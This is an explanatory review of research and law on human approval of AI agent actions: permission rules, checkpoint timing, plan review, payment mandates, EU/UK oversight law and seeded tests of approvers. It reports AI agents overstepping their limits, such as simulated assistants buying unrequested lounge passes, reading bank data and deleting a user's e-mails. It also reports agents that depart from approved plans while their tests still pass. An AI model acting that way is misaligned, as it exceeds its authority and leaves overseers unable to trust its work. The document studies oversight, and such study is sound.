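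### Rules that people write for themselves

Yan compared three ways of giving permission in a study of 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day as it sorted their e-mail, got them to the airport and tidied up their trip plans. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

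One group ruled on every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model had already allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
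|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among participants recruited earlier, but only 16 of them had written rules.

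The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and ten were "allow" rules. Under the "ask" rules, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions went back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This doesn't explain why the rules group approved so much of what it saw. Someone with an "ask" rule faces the same question as someone who rules on everything, so the two groups should have answered it about equally well. Part of the difference may be that the strictest people chose "never" and so received no requests, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. That can't explain all of it, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of them bought the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have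 refused it, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 32% of those who ruled on everything. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk, or took each request as a sign that the assistant was behaving, but we can't tell from Yan's experiment.

The result for automated review is also discouraging. The model flagged every case of overreach, but people then approved almost half of those cases, even though seven of the ten requests they saw deserved refusal. If the system had blocked all ten actions without asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the tasks required, such as booking the ride to the airport.

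Choosing "ask" was understandable. One rule for spending had to cover both the ride, which people needed, and the lounge pass, which they hadn't requested. For private information, 23 of the 35 also chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach. They had no way of knowing what the assistant would try to read.

Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks about new recipients. Before the user chooses "ask", the system could also show what kinds of requests that rule would produce. Neither idea has been tested yet. A rule works only if software can tell which actions it covers. When Yan had a language model sort real tools into categories and simulated "never" rules, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.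 For anything important, a rule should therefore name a folder, a recipient or an amount that ordinary software can match exactly.

### Is an action the user approves still overreach?

The overreaching action that people approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 109 participants asked to approve it, 98 did. Yan counts the call as overreach because it wasn't part of the assigned tasks. But it did no obvious harm and might have been useful, so many of those who allowed it probably thought it was a good idea.

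The agent's proposal went beyond the request, but once a user has understood it and said yes, the agent has permission. I would therefore count the proposal as overreach, but not the action the user approved. An agent that keeps proposing extras still takes up its user's attention, even if the user likes some of them.

This makes "overreach blocked" an imperfect measure of protection, though it doesn't overturn Yan's comparison. Without the airport call, people approved 32% of the overreach they saw when they decided everything themselves, 40% with automated review and 61% with their own rules.

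Some of the other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle several examples, such as reading their private messages unasked. Participants in the rules group later received 56 requests for actions matching examples to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may not have read the request. The messages and money were fictional, so participants had no real wishes about them.

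An approval should count as permission only if the user had the right to agree and the request showed what the action would do. The request to send "report.csv" did not show this.

### When to check within a task

An agent can also stop partway through a task and ask whether its work so far is right. Stopping after every step wastes the user's time, while waiting until the end can mean redoing everything after an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the stopping points.

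They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. The model adds up the time this takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work always takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

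T(i, j) = c + P(no error by step j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time to confirm the work, d the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, f the time to explain the correction, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has confirmed step j. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt, which takes the same time under every schedule. Working backwards from the last step, a program can find the schedule with the lowest total.

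An invented task has two steps. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing a step takes 60. We can ignore f, the time spent explaining a correction, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the check happens.

| Chance that each step is right | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.8 s | 36.7 s |
| 80% | 63.5 s | 57.5 s |

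Even a small drop in the agent's reliability makes the extra check worthwhile. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' model checked almost every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time, but only the final result when they succeeded 99% of the time.

They then tested the model's schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. Most participants (39 of 48) preferred the extra checks. The time saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

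All the tasks in this comparison contained an error. Extra checks can only add time to a task that goes well, so they would save less time on average with a reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues assumed that agents complete only about 30% of multi-step tasks correctly, a figure that is out of date for many kinds of work. As agents improve, the model's recommended number of checks will fall.

That would be a mistake for some actions, because the model counts only time. In the model, the agent can redo anything and the user recognises every error. In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. These checks have to come before the action, because a check made after a confidential file has gone to the wrong person is too late.

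### Whether people can judge a plan

Reviewing whole plans seems like a good use of people's attention, because one decision can cover many actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show they can tell good plans from bad ones.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. The paper counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

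Taking part in planning evidently didn't teach people when to trust the agent. Participants' trust was calibrated about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Three of the six original plans were correct, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%. On the three tasks with flawed plans, trust was calibrated between 3% and 27% of the time.

Editing sometimes made the plans worse. On a five-point scale, the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 when participants could change them. Editing did help with one badly flawed plan, which put two currency exchanges into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Editing that plan raised the share of participants who got the right result from zero to between 10% and 13%.

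In another task, the agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could check its actions got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. The agent chose the wrong itinerary after people had seen the plan, so reading the plan more closely would not have prevented the mistake.

People can also change their minds during the work, so a plan made at the start may not match what they want later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw users revise what counted as a correct answer as the agent made progress, and some changed the plan after seeing the final result.

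### Making a plan easier to review

Better agents write better plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to notice. For *WAYPOINT* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the code later. That is sensible for code but not for a payment. One interviewee described a plan that couldn't be carried out because it missed a network restriction recorded in another team's documentation.

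Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and the evidence for each. It also marks unusual decisions and shows how to test every part of the work. Reviewers can comment on a line or reject an assumption. Sixteen participants with software experience each planned one new feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

With the new tool, people spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan, compared with 8.2 minutes. They made more requests about how the software should behave (15 compared with 7) and about tests or other evidence (20 compared with 6). They also felt more ready to let the agent carry out the plan, rating their readiness at 3.88 out of 5 instead of 3.38. But they did no better on a comprehension quiz. As with the displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people may have gained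 confidence without gaining understanding. However, the quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed an improvement in their understanding of the plan.

Accepting a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans without supervision and checked whether they followed the requests from participants that the plans included. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with the new tool and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. One participant had asked for a shared component so that the agent wouldn't have to change 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the component, used it in one place, and changed the rest individually.

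The two sets of requests differed, so the new tool may not explain all of the improvement. But it required the agent to record evidence for each test, and most of the broken promises under the ordinary modes concerned tests and final checks. The code passed every test of the requested features in all 32 cases, including one in which the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. A system therefore has to compare the finished work with the plan as well as test whether the code runs.

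### A plan that software can enforce

A plan protects the user better if it sets limits that a program can check. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs chemistry experiments in an automated laboratory. Software first checks that the instrument can run the planned method. A person then sees the goal, the method, the samples the agent may use and how many injections it may make into the instrument. Nothing reaches the instrument unless the person approves. After that one approval, the agent chooses each experiment itself, and the software checks each one against those limits.

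This works well because the limits are numbers and lists. "Fix the login bug" gives a program much less to check, but the plan could limit the agent to changing files in one folder and bar it from installing or publishing anything. The agent would then have to ask before going outside those limits. Felder and colleagues likewise recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

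Payment companies want such limits to be signed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a purchase in signed documents called mandates. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the original design, in which one mandate recorded the user's instruction and another the specific basket of goods. The current design has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays.

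A mandate can be open, stating limits such as a budget and which cards the agent may use, or closed, authorising a particular purchase at a particular price. If the user is present, they see and approve the final checkout. Otherwise, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent later closes them on the user's behalf. The companies that verify the payment always receive a closed mandate, and if the agent signed it, they must check it against the user's limits.

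The signature proves what the user agreed to, which may differ from what they wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that the limits can be enforced even if they don't faithfully express the user's intent. Suppose you ask an agent for a birthday present for an eight-year-old that costs less than €50 and arrives by Friday. A program can enforce the price and the date, but the agent could still buy kitchen scales. People can also sign a mandate without reading it, in which case the signature mainly helps the seller win a dispute over the purchase.

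The standards are still unsettled. AP2's first version covered only purchases with the user present, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) used version 0.2 in September. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for purchases by agents and asked for comments. The framework is meant to let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In a World Economic Forum article that September, the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, was still calling for open standards to verify a person's consent and limits.

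### Matching the unit to the action

The evidence suggests using each unit for the decisions that people can make well at that point.

| What the person approves | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A standing rule | Actions that are almost always fine, or never acceptable, and that software can recognise exactly | Classes that mix wanted and unwanted actions |
| A plan with limits | The scope and method of a task with many steps | Details that emerge later, and steps the agent changes |
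| The work so far | Long tasks in which early mistakes spread but the agent can redo the work | Anything irreversible |
| A single action | Deletions, payments and messages whose exact details matter | Long runs of routine requests |

Standing rules, plan approvals and single-action approvals can work together. Standing rules can settle the clear cases first, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. An approved plan can settle many of the remaining cases, because software can let the agent act within the plan's limits and ask for approval only before exceeding them. Some products already use a simpler combination. Wang and colleagues report that the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code.

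In the branch example, a deny rule would protect the release branches whatever the user said that day. The plan might read, "Delete branches on your machine that nobody has changed for six months; leave the server alone." The user could approve or correct that in a few seconds. The agent could then delete the local branches without asking about each one, if the system saved what it needed to restore them. If the agent later found 14 old branches on the server, it would have to show the user the exact list before deleting any of them.

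If the user had already approved a plan that listed the 14 names and their owners, a second request would add nothing unless something had changed. But approving a plan described only as "tidy up the server" shouldn't count as approval for deleting them. Nor should approving a plan silently cancel a rule that requires the agent to ask. The plan would have to show which of its actions that rule covers, so that the user knows they are deciding on those too.

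None of these studies tested such a combination. It could fail as Yan's rules did if people approve a vague plan because they expect to catch any problems when a later request comes, and then approve that request because it fits the plan.

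## What does the law count as meaningful human oversight?

EU and UK law regulates human oversight mainly when a system helps to decide something important about a person, such as whether they get a job or a loan. The rules cover an agent that screens job applications and asks a recruiter to approve each rejection, but most of them don't apply when a programmer approves the deletion of 14 branches.

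### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
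- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or something similar.

A "refuse" button is therefore not enough. A recruiter may be free to refuse any rejection the agent proposes, but won't know which ones to refuse without knowing, for instance, that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications.

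The organisation that uses the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. For example, a provider can warn recruiters about automation bias, but the employer decides how many applications they have to review in an hour.

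The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components. The second covers the uses listed in the Act's *Annex III*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, which include recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and decisions about public benefits. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, so an employer can't escape the rules by having a recruiter approve every rejection. The Act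 exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as an agent that evaluates applicants normally would.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also classify a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines are not binding, but on this reading many companies that sell general office agents would have to meet the human oversight requirements.

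These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days before the first deadline and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

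### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

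European regulators have tried to stop organisations from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" at the end. Their joint guidelines, which the Spanish regulator AEPD quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, require oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies a computer's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

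The Dutch regulator acknowledged in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator's later guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. A recruiter who sees only the agent's score and reasons would probably not meet this requirement, however carefully they read them.

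Reviewers may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a case in which advisers were allowed to override a system's classifications but often couldn't because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed that it no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped this proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament were due to follow.

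### Scores that people merely follow

The Court's 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend.

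The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know.

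Earlier automated steps can therefore still be a legal problem even when a person acts at the end of the process. However, the Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and it was ruling on a case in which one company produced the score and another used it. If an employer runs its own screening agent, the more direct question is whether the recruiter's review is meaningful.

### The UK's 2025 rule

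The UK has put the regulators' idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report from London's local-government innovation office, still uses the European guidelines to explain the term.

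In the EU, a decision that fails the test is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. However, the organisation responsible must tell the people affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the UK regulator, the ICO, distinguishes this "human intervention" from "human involvement" in the original decision. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and can prevent it from being solely automated. Intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for a review, and the reviewer must be able to change the result. An approval request is a form of involvement, so offering rejected applicants an appeal doesn't make up for a recruiter who approved their rejections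 without looking.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance specifically for agents. According to a summary by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), it recommends that organisations require human approval at important points, and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. These triggers would cover an agent's request to delete a team's branches, which Article 22 would not cover because the deletion is not a decision about a person.

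A Singaporean case study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails, adds that the agent must not be able to tamper with its own off switch. The switch should therefore run on separate infrastructure.

The report accompanying the Consensus concludes that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. It also cites companies' submissions to NIST, the US standards body. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identified approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

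These companies sell agents, which are easier to sell if they interrupt less. But studies by other researchers also suggest that long runs of harmless requests make people less attentive, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting the companies. A bigger problem is that software usually has to identify which actions are uncertain, and it may rate a mistaken action as certain.

Article 22 depends on how a decision affects the person, so an agent's confidence or good record would not satisfy it. Unless one of the exceptions applies, an employer must still review rejections even if its agent is 99% sure or the agent's last 10,000 decisions were good. Microsoft's proposal can be compatible with the law if rejecting an applicant always counts as high-impact. Relaxing approval as the agent's record improves is harder to reconcile with the law.

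### Is it meaningful to approve 97% of requests?

Suppose an agent proposes to reject 1,000 job applicants. Automated checks confirm that each application is complete, each e-mail goes to the right person and no company rule forbids the rejection. A recruiter then approves 970 of the rejections.

None of these laws sets a maximum approval rate, so other facts would have to settle whether the review was meaningful.

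| Fact | Suggests a meaningful review | Suggests a token gesture |
|---|---|---|
| What the recruiter sees | The application, the job requirements and the agent's reasons | A score and a note that the checks passed |
| Time spent | Enough to read the application | Three hours for all 1,000, or about 11 seconds each |
| The 30 refusals | Applicants the agent had misjudged | Spelling mistakes in the e-mails |
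| What a refusal does | The applicant stays in the running | The agent proposes the same rejection again, or the recruiter has to justify the delay |
| Competence | The recruiter knows the job and the agent's usual mistakes | The recruiter has had no training in either |
| Known mistakes | The recruiter refuses most wrongful rejections | The recruiter approves most of them |

What the recruiter sees matters most, because someone without access to the application can't consider all the relevant data. The time spent on a decision is weaker evidence. Eleven seconds is too short to read most applications, but might be enough to confirm that someone lacks a licence the job legally requires. Spending longer doesn't prove that the recruiter was thinking about the application, as the circuit board experiment showed.

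Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters why the recruiter agrees with the agent so often. A recruiter who reads each application first and independently reaches the same conclusion 97% of the time isn't relying on the agent, but one who approves a rejection because the agent proposed it is relying on the agent as the lenders relied on SCHUFA's scores. The employer would need evidence to show which happened, such as notes the recruiter made before seeing the agent's proposal.

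An automated check can also make a decision about an applicant, as a filter that rejects everyone without a particular certificate does, unlike a check of an e-mail address. If 5,000 people apply and the filter rejects 4,000 before the recruiter sees anything, those 4,000 rejections are solely automated, however well the recruiter reviews the rest. An employer that wants software to do the sanity checks should therefore let it correct or hold back the agent's actions, but not reject applicants on its own without a legal basis.

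Under the AI Act, the screening agent would be high-risk even if the recruiter's review were excellent. If the request did not let the recruiter see the application, or the recruiter had no time to read it, the provider or the employer would struggle to show that it had met its duties.

### Does requiring a person make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. Reviewers often miss an algorithm's mistakes and don't reliably know when to override it. The requirement then gives a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed system because a person will check its output, and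 both the government and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

Some European authorities share part of this concern. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight.

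A defender of the laws can reply that a review isn't meaningful if the recruiter can't recognise the agent's mistakes, so the GDPR treats the rejections as solely automated. On this reading, Green's evidence is a reason to find that an employer has broken the law. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, which human oversight can't replace. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain.

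This is a good reply to the claim that the laws themselves legitimise flawed systems, but it depends on enforcement. Outsiders, including rejected applicants, can't easily tell whether a recruiter reads every application or none. Regulators could partly address this by requiring organisations to show that their reviewers catch mistakes. Green's proposal is similar but stricter. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

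Green's criticism applies less to appeals. Most of the evidence against human reviewers is about people looking for mistakes that nobody has pointed out. An applicant who appeals can point out the mistake, for example that the agent overlooked a driving licence on the second page. Checking such a claim is much easier than finding one bad rejection among hundreds. But appeals help only applicants who find out that they can appeal and make the effort to do so.

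## How can an organisation test whether its approvals work?

An organisation can't tell whether its approvers catch unwanted actions unless it knows which actions were unwanted, and its ordinary records don't show that. Careful and careless approvers can have the same approval rate. They can also spend the same time on each request, as the circuit-board experiment showed. Approvers' confidence isn't a reliable measure by itself either, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment felt almost as sure of their work when it contained a hidden defect.

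Confidence becomes informative if the organisation compares it with the right answers. Hossain and colleagues did this with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence is a probability from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Participants who saw only a short description of the action scored 0.210, while those who saw the display arranged around the action's consequence scored 0.143.

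### Two rates that belong together

The basic results of any test are the share of unwanted actions that people approve and the share of wanted actions that they approve. Either is easy to improve alone. For example, an approver who refuses everything never approves an unwanted action. Hossain and colleagues therefore reported both.

Combining the two error rates into a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and accuracy was 68.3% with the short description and 80.8% with the consequence display. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, the same error rates would give accuracies of 91.2% and 85.7%, so the display that stops more unsafe actions would look worse. Someone who approved every request would score higher than both, at 99%.

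### Ability to tell actions apart, and readiness to refuse

Approvers may refuse more unwanted actions because they have become better at recognising them, or because they refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that each request arouses some degree of suspicion in the approver, who refuses it if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Unwanted actions arouse more suspicion on average, but some wanted actions arouse just as much. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that two AI systems can lead their users to equally accurate decisions while shifting that threshold in different ways.

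Let H be the share of unwanted actions that people refuse, and F the share of wanted actions that they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of zero means that the approver refuses wanted and unwanted actions at the same rate. A positive c means that the approver leans towards approval, and a lower c means that they refuse more readily.

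With the short description, participants refused 45.0% of unsafe actions and 8.3% of wanted ones:

d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26, and c ≈ 0.75.

With the consequence display, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%:

d′ = 0.701 − (−1.073) ≈ 1.77, and c ≈ 0.19.

So they told the two kinds of action apart better and were also more inclined to refuse. The second change is more certain. The 95% interval is roughly 0 to 1.1 for the rise in d′ and 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. These intervals treat every decision as independent, but they should be wider because each participant made 12 of the decisions.

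These figures also pool 20 people per display, which hides differences between them. A refusal rate of 45% could come from 20 people who each caught about half of the unsafe actions, or from nine who caught them all and 11 who caught none. Each participant saw only six unsafe actions, too few for a useful individual score. Someone who refuses all of them or none has no finite d′. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding half an error. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) did this for participants who raised no false alarms.

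The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among wanted actions as among unwanted ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for airport screeners. When they told 31 screeners to flag bags more readily, d′ fell, although the screeners had presumably not become less able. They recommend also calculating

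dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)], with s = 0.5.

By this measure the two displays score 0.72 and 1.57, a larger gap than before. None of the studies of approval requests shows which formula suits such requests, so an organisation should always publish the two plain rates beside any score of this kind.

### Fake threats in real baggage

To calculate these rates, an organisation needs requests that it knows are unwanted. It can create them by running seeded tests, which place harmless imitations of bad requests in the normal flow of work.

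Airports have long tested their screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the fake removed. In the EU, screeners who find too few of the fakes have to take extra training.

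In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding a smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fakes, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

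One reason for the gap may be that many fakes are easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons, and they may also come to recognise the stored images. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same guns before. The system also provided no usable data on false alarms, one of the two essential measures.

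It also matters who runs the tests. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from the US government's audit office, reports that an outside contractor repeated covert tests at 40 American airports. At most of them, screeners did worse than when local staff ran the tests. Officials already suspected that the local tests weren't staying secret, and the contractor's first results appeared to confirm it.

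### Seeded tests for approval requests

A seeded approval request must not be able to run anything. Anthropic ensured this in its study of 1,053 testers by changing only the text the testers saw. In real work, though, that method conflicts with binding, because the person answers about the fake action and not the real one behind it. The system would have to discard the answer and ask again about the real action, as airports do with the bag. It is simpler to insert a separate request with no action behind it. The system should tell approvers right after they answer that the request was a test, or they might try to repair damage that never happened.

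Approvers should also know in advance that tests occur. The airport's screeners knew, and Chen and Howe told their participants because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Knowing probably makes people more careful, but as long as the tests continue, that extra care is part of the process the organisation is measuring. *Human review*, from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to make sure that reviewers of automated decisions give meaningful input.

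The fake requests should resemble the unwanted actions that would reach a person. If automated checks already block any command that deletes a home directory, testing people with such commands measures a skill they never use. It is better to take a real past request and change one thing, such as adding nine of the colleagues' branches to a list of the user's own. The change has to contradict something the user wrote, because otherwise a user who approves the unexpected action may want it. The fake requests should also vary. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of pictures did nothing to help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Fake deletions may likewise do little to make people watch for leaked data.

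The organisation can also use ordinary requests, most of which are wanted, to measure mistaken refusals. Someone can review the requests that approvers refused and count how many they should have approved.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an approver sees 50 fake requests that should be refused and approves ten. The estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 34%. An approver who catches all 50 may still miss some real ones. Someone with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n fakes, so an approver who misses 5.8% of unwanted actions still has a 5% chance of catching all 50. Comparing two designs is harder. If people approve 20 of 50 fakes with one display and ten of 50 with another, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

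Collecting 50 results can also take a long time. At one fake per 50 requests, someone who answers 20 requests a day needs 125 working days. Good automated checks lengthen the wait because they leave fewer requests to hide the fakes among. Many organisations will therefore have to pool the results of all their approvers, which tests the process but not the individuals.

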